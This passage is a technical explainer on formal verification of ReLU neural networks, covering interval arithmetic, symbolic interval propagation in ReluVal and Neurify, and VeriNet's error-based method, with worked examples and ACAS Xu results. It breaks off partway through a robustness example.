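# Symbolic interval propagation for neural network verification and the VeriNet tool

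## What does it mean to verify a neural network?

Verifying a neural network means trying to prove by computation that a trained network meets a stated condition for every input in a given set, or to find an input that breaks the condition. Symbolic interval propagation, one technique for doing this, computes guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs by passing linear formulas through its layers. VeriNet, a tool by Patrick Henriksen and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London, uses such bounds to help determine whether the condition holds.

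### The network as a function

A feed-forward neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights A, adds a list of constants b (the biases), and applies an activation function σ, usually to each number separately. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) writes this as σ(Ax + b). The network is the composition of its layers, and each number in a layer's result belongs to one neuron. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so the trained network is an ordinary mathematical function.

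Most verification work concerns one activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The neuron is called active in the first case and inactive in the second.

Bollig gives an example small enough to read. It has two inputs, three hidden ReLU neurons and one output:

N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

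The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first adds x₁ − x₂ if x₁ is larger and 0 otherwise, so the network computes the larger of its two inputs. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5, the hidden neurons hold 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5.

Once we know which neurons are active, we can write the formula without a maximum. For instance, when x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, the first two neurons are active and the third contributes nothing, so the output is (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear, with one piece for each pattern of active and inactive neurons that some input produces. A network with N neurons can have up to 2^N patterns, which accounts for much of the difficulty of verification.

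### Why testing is not enough

Bollig's second example has the same shape but untidy weights, more like those that training produces. It also roughly computes the maximum for some inputs, returning 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). These three tests do not reveal its error at (−3, −2), where the maximum is −2 but all three hidden neurons are inactive, so the output is the final bias, 0.07.

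In image classifiers, such failures can lie very close to inputs that the network handles correctly. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Search methods can find such inputs, and anyone can confirm the misclassification by running the network on them. But a search that finds no adversarial examples does not prove that there are none. The allowed alterations form a continuum, and Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that evaluating a network on finitely many of them cannot guarantee its behaviour on the rest.

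The same problem arises outside image recognition, for example in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Reluplex* that this is insufficient for the networks, because a faulty region may lie between the simulated points.

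### The verification query

A verification query consists of a network f with n inputs and m outputs, a box of allowed inputs, and a condition on the outputs. The box gives each input xₖ a lower limit lₖ and an upper limit uₖ. The condition combines linear inequalities in the outputs with "and" and "or". The network is safe for that query if f(x) meets the condition for every x in the box. Otherwise it is unsafe, and any x in the box whose output violates the condition is a counterexample. Henriksen and Lomuscio use this form in *DEEPSPLIT*. Singh and colleagues call the input part the precondition and the output part the postcondition.

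The most common query is local robustness. It concerns an image that a classifier f correctly assigns to class c, and a box containing every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most some small ε. The classifier gives each image x one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The query is whether f(x)_c > f(x)_t for every x in the box and every other class t. Henriksen and Lomuscio consider only this query in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, the paper that introduced VeriNet.

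Robustness is a popular property to verify because it does not require a mathematical definition of when a picture shows, for example, a dog. Such a definition is extremely hard to write, and Bollig remarks that if we could write one, we would probably not need a neural network. Robustness takes one labelled picture as given and requires only that its neighbours receive the same label. Each proof therefore covers only the neighbourhood of one picture.

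ACAS Xu allows broader statements because its inputs have physical meanings. Each of the 45 networks takes the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It outputs scores for five advisories, and the lowest score marks the best action. The first property that Katz and colleagues tested is that if the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away, the aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less, then the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500. This property bounds a single score and involves no classification. Another property covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and approaching, and requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. This condition contains an "or" because it holds if any of the four other advisories scores lower.

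Choosing the condition takes judgement. Katz and colleagues also required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow, and they found counterexamples in 35 networks. This behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, whatever it was.

### How bounds settle a query

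Concrete bounds on an output are two numbers that the output cannot fall below or rise above for any input in the box. If a program can compute an upper bound of 1,500 or less on the "clear of conflict" score, this proves the first ACAS Xu property.

Local robustness can be verified by computing an upper bound on the score of each other class minus the score of the correct class. In any counterexample, this difference is zero or more for at least one other class. If all the upper bounds are negative, no counterexample exists, so the network is safe. A classifier with ten classes requires nine such bounds.

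Suppose the correct class scores between 2.0 and 5.0 over the whole input box, and a rival class scores between 0.5 and 1.8. The rival's score minus the correct class's score is at most 1.8 − 2.0 = −0.2, so the rival can never win. If the rival's upper bound were 3.1 instead, the maximum difference would be 1.1, and the query would remain open. There might still be no counterexample, because the input that raises the rival's score to 3.1 may also raise the correct class's score to 4. Henriksen and Lomuscio therefore bound the difference directly, which gives a tighter result than subtracting separate bounds.

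Bounds that take little computation usually include some outputs the network cannot produce, along with all those it can. Such a set of outputs is called an over-approximation. Verifiers commonly obtain one by replacing each activation function with two straight lines that enclose it, which gives a relaxed network that is easier to analyse. If the condition holds for every output of the relaxed network, it also holds for the real one. If it fails for some input, that input is only a candidate counterexample, and the verifier must run the real network on it. If the real network meets the condition on that input, the counterexample is spurious, meaning that the relaxation produced it.

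A verifier is *sound* if it never reports "safe" when a counterexample exists. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it can decide every query of a given kind. Over-approximation is sound but not complete, because its "safe" answers are correct but it leaves some safe queries undecided. VeriNet is sound, and it is complete for ReLU networks but not for networks with the S-shaped activation functions sigmoid and tanh.

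By contrast, SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), relies on sampling. It evaluates the network at many points, refines the most extreme outputs by optimisation, and reports that a property holds if those outputs rule out a violation. Samples can miss the true extremes, so the computed range may be too small. SobolBox's own description, reproduced in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues' (2026) *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, calls these results "high-confidence but unsound".

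### Why exact answers are expensive

A linear program (LP) is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. For example, the largest value of x₁ + 2x₂ is 8 when neither variable is negative and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4. Algorithms can solve LPs in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

For a single pattern of active and inactive ReLU neurons, the network is linear, and searching for a counterexample is a linear programming problem. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons and so up to 2^300 patterns. A complete verifier has to rule out all of them, preferably in large groups.

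Katz and colleagues gave a proof that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds solutions in polynomial time in every case, and such an algorithm for one of these problems would yield one for all of them. The proof translates a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of the form "q₁ or q₂ or q₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, each clause becomes

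1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

which equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the clauses, and its output reaches the number of clauses exactly when the choice satisfies them all.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original argument by Katz and colleagues. Katz and colleagues had proposed checking a guessed counterexample, but they did not show that one short enough to check efficiently always exists, since a real number may need infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of each ReLU neuron and check the guess with a linear program. The difficulty therefore lies in finding the right neuron states, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit. The paper also repaired a faulty method for keeping real-valued inputs close to 0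 or 1, and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Proving that *no* counterexample exists is the complement of finding one, and it is coNP-complete. A counterexample is short evidence that a network is unsafe, but nobody knows of comparably short evidence of safety that works in general. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that proving safety is the task of complete verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN.

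*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification stays coNP-complete even for ReLU networks only four neurons wide, with a single input between 0 and 1. A rough answer can also be hard to compute. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), approximating a network's maximum output within any constant factor is NP-hard.

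Unless P = NP, then, every complete verifier's running time will grow faster than polynomially on some queries. An incomplete verifier can stay fast, but it leaves some queries undecided. These worst-case limits don't determine how hard a particular network is to verify. Katz and colleagues often observed that after they had split about 10% of the ReLU neurons into active and inactive cases, tighter bounds settled the state of all the others. Their program proved the first ACAS Xu property for 41 of the 45 networks using about 1.5 million splits in total, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of active and inactive neurons. It still took some 110 hours, and the remaining four networks timed out.

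### The main families of verifiers

Verifiers differ mostly in how they handle the ReLU patterns. Those based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), such as Reluplex, treat the query as a logical formula over linear inequalities, guess neuron states when necessary, and backtrack when a guess leads to a contradiction. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) extends the LP with a variable that must be 0 or 1 for each undecided ReLU, and leaves the search to a general-purpose solver. Reachable-set methods compute an exact geometric description of all possible values at each layer and check the final set against the condition. Bound propagation computes bounds from a relaxed network. Where the bounds are inconclusive, complete tools split neurons into cases, a procedure known as branch and bound.

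These families overlap in practice. α,β-CROWN, which took first place at VNN-COMP 2026, is a bound-propagation tool that also uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. Symbolic interval propagation belongs to the bound-propagation family. Unlike the simplest method in that family, which passes plain number ranges from layer to layer, it tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs. VeriNet uses it to compute bounds, and adds an LP solver, a local search for counterexamples and case splitting when the bounds alone do not settle the query.

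## Why are plain interval bounds loose, and how do symbolic bounds tighten them?

Interval arithmetic, the least computationally demanding way to bound a network's outputs, performs the network's calculations on ranges instead of single numbers. The resulting ranges are sound but often much wider than necessary, and symbolic bounds remove part of this excess.

### The rules of interval arithmetic

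The notation [a, b] means the range from a to b. Adding two ranges adds their lower ends and their upper ends. Subtraction pairs opposite ends, so [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c], because a difference is smallest when the first number is smallest and the second is largest. Multiplying a range by a negative number multiplies both ends and swaps their order.

A linear layer with weights W and biases b needs only these rules. If the incoming values lie between l and u, then the results z = Wx + b lie between

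W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b

where W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ contains the negative ones, and both have zeros elsewhere. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

Applying these rules layer by layer takes little more computation than running the network. In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) rank this method as the fastest and loosest of the main bound-propagation methods, and say its bounds are often too wide to be useful on deep networks.

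### The dependency problem

If x lies in [0, 1], x − x is always 0, but interval subtraction gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1] because it allows the first x to be 0 while the second is 1. This dependency problem is severe in neural networks because the neurons in a layer all depend on the same inputs.

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the verifier ReluVal, gives a small example in which a network steers an unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are the distance x to an intruder, which lies in [4, 6], and the intruder's approach angle y, which lies in [1, 5]. Two hidden ReLU neurons receive 2x + 3y and x + y. The network outputs the steering angle, which is the first neuron's output minus the second's and must not exceed 20.

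Interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] for the first neuron and [5, 11] for the second. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing, and the output range is [11 − 11, 27 − 5] = [0, 22], which does not settle the query. But the output cannot be 22, because the first neuron is 27 only at x = 6 and y = 5, while the second is 5 only at x = 4 and y = 1.

Plain interval bounds become loose when one layer feeds another. Within a single linear layer, each input enters each neuron's sum only once, so the range for each neuron is exact, as *InTAct* (2025) points out. But intervals don't record how the neurons' values are related. The pairs of values that the two hidden neurons can take together form a slanted region, and intervals enclose it in an axis-aligned box. The next layer starts from that box and encloses its image in another one, so the excess builds up with depth.

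A better choice of weights can't always avoid this. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that for any ReLU network that classifies three particular points on a line, interval arithmetic cannot prove some true robustness statement about those points. A sharper result covers networks with one hidden layer, where the points are at 2, 4, 6 and so on, their labels alternate, and the network must be robust within a distance α of each. Interval arithmetic cannot prove this for any such network once there are 2/α + 5 points (rounded up), which is nine points for α = 0.5. Some networks with one hidden layer are robust on this data, so the limitation comes from interval arithmetic.

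### Carrying formulas instead of numbers

Symbolic interval propagation postpones the step from formulas to numbers. In the steering example, neither 2x + 3y nor x + y can be negative within the box, so both formulas pass through their ReLUs unchanged. The output is then

(2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y

which is at least 4 + 2 = 6 and at most 6 + 10 = 16. The range [6, 16] proves that the angle stays below 20. It is also exact, since the network really does produce both 6 and 16.

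A linear formula over a box reaches its minimum when every input with a positive coefficient is at the lower end of its interval and every input with a negative coefficient is at the upper end. It reaches its maximum at the opposite ends. Over the same box, 3x − 2y + 1 is therefore at least 12 − 10 + 1 = 3 and at most 18 − 2 + 1 = 17. These concrete bounds are exact because each input occurs once in the formula and the inputs vary independently, so some point in the box combines all the chosen ends. α,β-CROWN finishes its bound computation in the same way, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*.

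Linear layers add no looseness to exact formulas, because a weighted sum of linear formulas is another linear formula in which matching terms can cancel. If a network had only linear layers, its symbolic bounds would be exact at any depth. Symbolic propagation improves on interval arithmetic only when there are terms to cancel, though. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that the two methods give the same result for a plain sum of separate inputs.

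### What ReluVal does at an unstable ReLU

Real networks have ReLUs whose input can be negative or positive within the box. No linear function of the inputs exactly describes the output of such an unstable neuron.

ReluVal stores a lower and an upper formula for each neuron and reads concrete bounds off them. If the neuron's input can never be positive, both formulas become 0. If it can never be negative, ReluVal keeps both. In the unstable case the lower formula becomes 0, and the upper formula generally becomes a number, namely its own largest value. (ReluVal keeps the upper formula if that formula never drops below zero, which is possible when the two formulas differ.)

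*Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of this loss. The inputs x and y lie in [4, 6] and [4.5, 5]. Two hidden ReLU neurons receive 2x + 3y and x − y, and the network subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's. Since x − y ranges from −1 to 1.5, the second neuron is unstable, and ReluVal's rule would replace its output with the constant bounds 0 and 1.5. The network's output then lies between 2x + 3y − 1.5 and 2x + 3y, which gives [20, 27].

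Plain intervals also give [20, 27], so one unstable neuron has removed the entire benefit of the formulas. The true range is [21.5, 26]. An output of 27 would require x = 6, y = 5 and a value of 0 at the second neuron, but the neuron's value is 1 for those inputs. The bounds 0 and 1.5 don't record how the neuron depends on x and y, so they can't rule this combination out.

Once a neuron's lower and upper formulas differ, bounds in later layers also become looser. To compute an upper bound, a linear layer has to use the upper formula with positive weights and the lower formula with negative weights. Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, show that a bound may then rely on a hidden neuron's upper formula along one path and on its lower formula along another. The bound still gives each input a single value, but it can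 treat a hidden neuron as having both its upper and lower values at once, so the dependency problem returns between hidden neurons.

### Bisecting the inputs

ReluVal also tightens bounds by splitting one input's range in half and bounding each half separately. If both halves meet the condition, so does the whole input region. In the steering example, even plain intervals succeed after one split. They give [2, 16] for y in [1, 3] and [6, 20] for y in [3, 5]. The combined range is [2, 20], which is just tight enough to prove that the output stays within the limit of 20.

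Smaller boxes also make neurons stable, which lets ReluVal keep more formulas. In the example with the unstable neuron, the box can be split at x = 5. When x is at least 5, x − y is never negative, so the network's output is exactly x + 4y and lies in [23, 26]. When x is at most 5, the neuron is still unstable, but its output is at most 0.5, and the network's output lies in [21, 25]. Combining the two ranges gives [21, 26], compared with [20, 27] before the split.

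Repeatedly cutting the input box into smaller boxes brings the bounds as close to the true range as desired. If we cut every input range into N equal parts, the excess width is at most 2Lw/N, where w is the width of the original box and L is a constant that limits how much the network's interval calculation can widen a range. But the number of boxes is N to the power of the number of inputs. With ten parts per input, an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, needs 100,000 boxes, and a 784-pixel image needs 10^784.

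ReluVal therefore chooses which input range to bisect by computing bounds on the gradient of the output with respect to each input, multiplying them by the width of that input's range, and picking the input with the largest product. Where the gradient keeps the same sign throughout a box, the output only rises or only falls with that input, so checking the two ends of its range is enough. ReluVal also runs the network on the midpoint of each box, which sometimes finds a counterexample.

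Verifiers still use input bisection for networks with few inputs. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. One of its rules for choosing which input to bisect multiplies each input's coefficient in the symbolic bound by the width of that input's range, much like ReluVal's rule. For networks with many inputs, splitting unstable neurons into their active and inactive cases is usually more practical.

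### ReluVal against Reluplex

In 2018, Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with Reluplex, the SMT-based verifier of Katz and colleagues, on the ACAS Xu networks. They used the ten properties from the Reluplex paper and five of their own. ReluVal was faster on all fifteen, by a factor of 200 on average, according to the paper.

The speed-ups behind that average vary widely, with a median of about 107 times. The second property took Reluplex about 34 hours and ReluVal almost 33. One of the added properties took Reluplex 43 minutes and ReluVal a tenth of a second, a speed-up of 24,580 times. ReluVal settled the first property in about four hours, including on the networks where Reluplex had timed out.

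These times compare whole programs, so they don't isolate the effect of symbolic bounds. ReluVal can also process separate boxes on separate processor cores, while Reluplex is hard to parallelise. A second experiment gives better evidence by comparing ReluVal's components with plain intervals plus bisection. Symbolic bounds reduced the average number of successive cuts by 49% and the running time by 99.99%. Running time can fall much more than the number of successive cuts because each additional level of cuts can double the number of boxes. Going from twenty levels to ten, for example, can reduce the number of boxes from about a million to about a thousand.

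ReluVal did less well on images. Wang and colleagues tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 512 neurons. It proved 956 of 1,000 images robust when each pixel could change by at most 1 unit, and 721 when the limit was 2. The proportion fell towards zero as they raised the limit to 5.

The ACAS Xu networks are still a standard test. *Learning to Split* (2025), for example, uses four of the original properties on all 45 networks to evaluate a method for choosing splits.

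### Adding formulas to other methods

Yang and colleagues applied ReluVal's idea to abstract interpretation, a general theory of computing with simplified sets that enclose every value a program can produce. The simplest such set is a box, and computing with boxes amounts to interval arithmetic. A zonotope is more detailed because it preserves some of the relations between quantities. It describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of error terms, which different quantities can share.

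Their method adds a formula for each neuron to whichever kind of set the verifier uses. Stable neurons keep their exact formulas, and each unstable neuron gets a new variable s with concrete bounds. In the example above, the output becomes 2x + 3y − s, with s between 0 and 1.5. The range is still [20, 27], but if later layers used s twice with opposite signs, the two terms would cancel, whereas ReluVal's concrete bounds could not.

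The paper proves that for fully connected ReLU networks, boxes with formulas are at least as precise as zonotopes without them, and that replacing the boxes with zonotopes while keeping the formulas adds no precision. The proof relies on the paper's zonotopes discarding all relations among unstable neurons, so it does not cover zonotope methods that preserve some of those relations. Zonotopes can still be more precise for max pooling, which outputs the largest of several values. In one of the paper's examples, they give [1, 4] where boxes with formulas give [0, 4].

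Experiments on handwritten digits show how strongly the bounds depend on the number of unstable neurons. Yang and colleagues allowed every pixel within a distance δ of full brightness to become brighter. For a network with 1,800 hidden neurons and δ = 0.1, boxes with formulas proved 1,773 neurons stable, compared with 469 for plain boxes and 770 for plain zonotopes. At δ = 0.6, boxes with formulas proved only 263 neurons stable, compared with 177 for plain boxes. For another image at δ = 0.6, boxes with formulas bounded one class score between about −71,000 and 79,000. The range from plain boxes was about three times as wide, but both ranges were too wide to be useful for verification.

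Tighter bounds also helped Reluplex, which does not have to split neurons already known to be stable. With bounds from interval and symbolic propagation, its total time on 25 robustness queries for an ACAS Xu network fell from 9.16 hours to 1.41 hours. On one query, the runs with and without these bounds gave different answers about whether a counterexample existed, so one answer was wrong.

### What to do where the function bends

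Later results suggest that the tighter bounds from keeping a formula at an unstable neuron justify the extra computation. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, measured output ranges for six ReLU networks with input ranges 0.02 wide. Plain intervals gave an average width of 210. A method that used 0 as the lower bound of each unstable neuron and a linear formula as the upper bound reduced this to about 22. Keeping one formula per neuron, with a new variable for the error at each unstable ReLU, reduced it to 0.41. The largest network dominates these averages, but the last method was the tightest on all six. On the largest network, it took 0.092 seconds on an ordinary processor, versus 0.058 for plain intervals.

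The ReluVal team had already taken this step with its next verifier, Neurify. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) reports that keeping a formula through unstable neurons removed on average about 60% more of the overestimation than ReluVal's method. However, the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that Neurify's range for a neuron does not always lie inside ReluVal's. Neurify's sloping line beneath the ReLU can fall below zero, whereas ReluVal uses a lower bound of 0, which is correct for any ReLU.

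Keeping a formula at an unstable ReLU therefore requires choosing a line to replace the function and accounting for the error that the line introduces.

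## How does VeriNet carry a formula through a ReLU?

VeriNet encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. It continues the neuron's formula along the lower line and records the distance to the upper line, called the error. Each later neuron then has one formula and a list of the errors propagated from earlier neurons.

### Two lines around the ReLU

Suppose the input z of a neuron lies between the concrete bounds l and u. A two-line relaxation of its activation function σ is a pair of linear functions r_l and r_u with

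r_l(z) ≤ σ(z) ≤ r_u(z) for every z from l to u.

Henriksen and Lomuscio call this a two-constraint relaxation. The lines only need to be valid between the concrete bounds l and u, so tighter bounds allow the lines to lie closer together.

A stable ReLU is linear on its whole range, and both lines coincide with it. For an unstable ReLU, where l is negative and u is positive, VeriNet uses the lines

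r_l(z) = uz/(u − l) and r_u(z) = u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line has the same slope, u/(u − l), but passes through the origin. For l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is z/2 + 1 and the lower line is z/2.

The vertical distance between the lines is −ul/(u − l), which is 1 in this example. This is also the largest distance between either line and the ReLU, because the ReLU touches the lower line at z = 0 and the upper line at both ends. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the two lines in Neurify, proved that no other choice of lines makes this distance smaller. Any valid upper line must be at least 0 at z = l and at least u at z = u, so at z = 0 it cannot pass below the line through (l, 0) and (u, u). A lower line closer to the ReLU at both ends would lie above the ReLU at z = 0.

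ReluVal's constant bounds, 0 and u, can be off by u, which is 2 in the example.

Other verifiers enclose the ReLU in a triangle, bounded above by the same line and below by both 0 and z. The triangle has half the area of the region between the parallel lines, but it has two lower edges, and a single formula can represent only one of them.

There are also sensible aims other than minimising the largest distance. For l = −3 and u = 1, the lower line is z/4, which falls to −0.75 at the left end. The constant 0 is also a valid lower line, and it matches the ReLU exactly on three quarters of the range. *Debona* (Brix and Noll, 2020) instead minimises the sum of the lower line's errors at the two ends. It therefore uses z as the lower line if l + u is at least 0, and the constant 0 otherwise. The lower and upper lines are then no longer parallel, but VeriNet's method requires them to be.

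### Neurify's published method

The 2018 Neurify paper gives each neuron a lower and an upper formula, as ReluVal does, and relaxes each formula according to its own concrete range. A lower formula that can never be positive becomes 0, and an upper formula that can never be negative stays unchanged. Otherwise, Neurify applies a line that bounds the ReLU from below to the lower formula and a line that bounds it from above to the upper formula. The two lines usually have different slopes.

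Neurify then passes the output formulas to an LP solver and splits an unstable neuron if the solver finds only a spurious counterexample. VeriNet later adopted this overall structure.

Wang and colleagues tested the sloping lines of Neurify's relaxation on three classifiers of handwritten digits, using 100 images and pixel changes of up to 25 units. The average output widths were 112, 230 and 1,271 with interval arithmetic, and 52, 102 and 624 with the relaxation. ReluVal settled 15% more image queries on average when they added the relaxation and left its input bisection unchanged.

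On the fifteen ACAS Xu properties, Neurify ranged from 45 times faster than ReluVal to slightly slower. The first property took ReluVal about four hours and Neurify under eight minutes. The Neurify paper gives an average speed-up of 20 times, though the ratios in its table average about 16. According to Henriksen's 2019 master's thesis, Neurify still bisected the inputs in these experiments, much like ReluVal. The tighter bounds therefore probably account for most of the speed-up.

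Keeping two formulas also brings back the dependency problem between hidden neurons, as in ReluVal. Suppose a value v lies between the formulas L(x) and U(x) and reaches a later neuron by two paths, with weights 1 and −½. The sum is v/2, so it is at most U(x)/2. A program that bounds the paths separately gets the looser bound U(x) − L(x)/2. Brix and Noll use this example to explain a feature of Neurify's code that the Neurify paper does not describe. The code keeps the paths apart until it has cancelled what it can.

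### One formula and a matrix of errors

By 2019, the code of both ReluVal and Neurify had switched to a single formula per neuron, a method called error-based symbolic interval propagation (ESIP). Meyer (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters*, credits Neurify with implementing ESIP first and the VeriNet paper with publishing the first description of it.

The method rests on a simple observation. The output of an unstable ReLU always lies between the two parallel lines, so it equals

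uz/(u − l) + tε, where ε = −ul/(u − l)

for some t between 0 and 1. The value of t depends on the input, but ESIP keeps only the fact that it lies in this range. Because the lines are parallel, ε is the same for every z, so the program can track it as an ordinary number. Every later neuron then has an input of the form

q(x) + t₁E₁ + t₂E₂ + …

where q is a linear formula in the network's inputs and each E is the error that one earlier neuron passes on to this one. The error matrix E contains these numbers, with one row per neuron in the current layer and one column per earlier neuron.

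At the start, the formulas are the inputs themselves and the matrix is empty. The first linear layer turns the inputs into the formulas for the first hidden neurons. At each hidden layer, ESIP then does the following:

1. It computes concrete bounds for each neuron. The lower bound l is the minimum of q over the input box plus all the negative errors in the neuron's row. The upper bound u is the maximum of q plus all the positive errors.
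2. It multiplies the neuron's formula and its row of errors by the slope of the lower line. The slope is u/(u − l) for an unstable neuron, 1 for an active one and 0 for an inactive one.
3. It appends a column for each neuron in the layer, with the new error ε in that neuron's own row and zeros elsewhere. Together, the new columns form a diagonal block.
4. It multiplies both the formulas and the error matrix by the next layer's weights W, and adds the biases b to the formulas only. The new formulas are Wq + b, and the new matrix is WE.

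A stable neuron has no error of its own, so in practice VeriNet leaves out its column. The matrix can still take up a lot of memory in large networks.

New errors are always positive, but negative weights can make them negative in later layers. A negative error means that raising the earlier neuron from its lower to its upper line would lower the current neuron. Setting t = 1 for every negative error and t = 0 for every positive one therefore gives the smallest value, and the reverse gives the largest. The real network corresponds to some choice of the t's, so the bounds are sound. The Neurify paper does not prove this for the single-formula method, but Henriksen's thesis does, by induction over the layers.

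ESIP is almost the same as a zonotope method that Singh, Gehr and colleagues published in 2018. Their formula runs midway between the two lines, and its error term varies from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. Henriksen notes that the two methods should produce the same output bounds.

### A network with two unstable neurons

Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and let

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂).

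The output y is never negative, and it is 0 at x₁ = x₂ = 0. If both neurons are active, y = 2x₁, and if only one is, y equals h₁ or h₂. None of these can exceed 2, so the true range is [0, 2].

In interval arithmetic, h₁ and h₂ each range over [−2, 2] and their ReLUs over [0, 2], which gives [0, 4] for y.

ESIP uses the same ranges to choose its lines. Both neurons get the slope ½ and a new error of 1, so their formulas after the ReLU are (x₁ + x₂)/2 and (x₁ − x₂)/2. In the sum, x₂ cancels:

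q = x₁, with errors 1 and 1.

The formula ranges from −1 to 1. There are no negative errors, so the lower bound is −1. The two positive errors raise the upper bound to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. ESIP therefore gives [−1, 3]. This is as wide as the interval result, but its upper bound is better and its lower bound is worse.

ESIP treats the t's as independent of the inputs and of each other, so part of the dependency problem remains. For a neuron with the range [−2, 2], the true value of t is |h|/2. Reaching the upper bound of 3 would require x₁ = 1 and t = 1 for both neurons, so h₁ and h₂ would each have to be 2 or −2. This is impossible because their sum is 2 when x₁ = 1. Reaching the lower bound would require x₁ = −1 and t = 0 for both neurons, so h₁ and h₂ would both have to be 0, but their sum is −2 when x₁ = −1.

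Since both methods are sound, a verifier can keep the better bound at each end, which here gives [0, 3]. The tighter range also helps in later layers. If y were the input of another ReLU, the range [−1, 3] would make that neuron unstable and add an error of 0.75. With [0, 3], the neuron is stable and adds no error.

VeriNet stores the best concrete bounds known for each neuron, including those from earlier cases in the search. Its successor, Henriksen and Lomuscio's DEEPSPLIT, first runs backward substitution, a form of symbolic propagation that works from a neuron back to the inputs. During ESIP, it then compares the two sets of bounds at each neuron and uses the tighter ones to place the lines.

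### How errors cancel across layers

The example above has only one hidden layer, so no error passes through a second ReLU. Henriksen's thesis works through a network where this happens. Its input x lies in [−1, 1], and its neurons compute

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(a), c = ReLU(−a), y = b + c.

Since a is never negative, b equals a and c is 0. The output is ReLU(x), with the range [0, 1]. ESIP computes the following, where the formulas and errors of a, b and c are those after the ReLU:

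| Neuron | Range before the ReLU | Formula | Error from a | Error from b | Error from c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | [−1, 1] | x/2 | 1/2 | – | – |
| b | [−1/2, 1] | x/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| c | [−1, 1/2] | −x/6 | −1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| y | no ReLU | x/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The error from a raises b by up to 1/3 and lowers c by up to 1/6. Both effects come from the same neuron and the same t, so they partly cancel and change y by at most 1/6. The bounds on y are [−1/6, 1]. Counting the two effects separately would have given [−1/3, 7/6].

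Neurify's published method, which uses two formulas per neuron, gives [−1/4, 1] for this network. (The thesis prints 5/4 as the upper bound because one of its upper lines has the constant ½ instead of ¼.) Plain interval arithmetic does better here, giving exactly [0, 1]. But Henriksen reports that symbolic bounds are usually much tighter on all but the smallest networks, and that ESIP usually improves on the two-formula method.

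Wang and colleagues had considered using one slope for both the lower and upper formulas, and pointed out that separate slopes give a smaller maximum error at each neuron. ESIP uses looser lines at individual neurons so that it can track their errors through the rest of the network.

### Comparing two outputs

The same cancellation helps with local robustness. Take the two hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ from before, and suppose the scores are

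rival: ReLU(h₁)
correct class: ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂) + 1.5.

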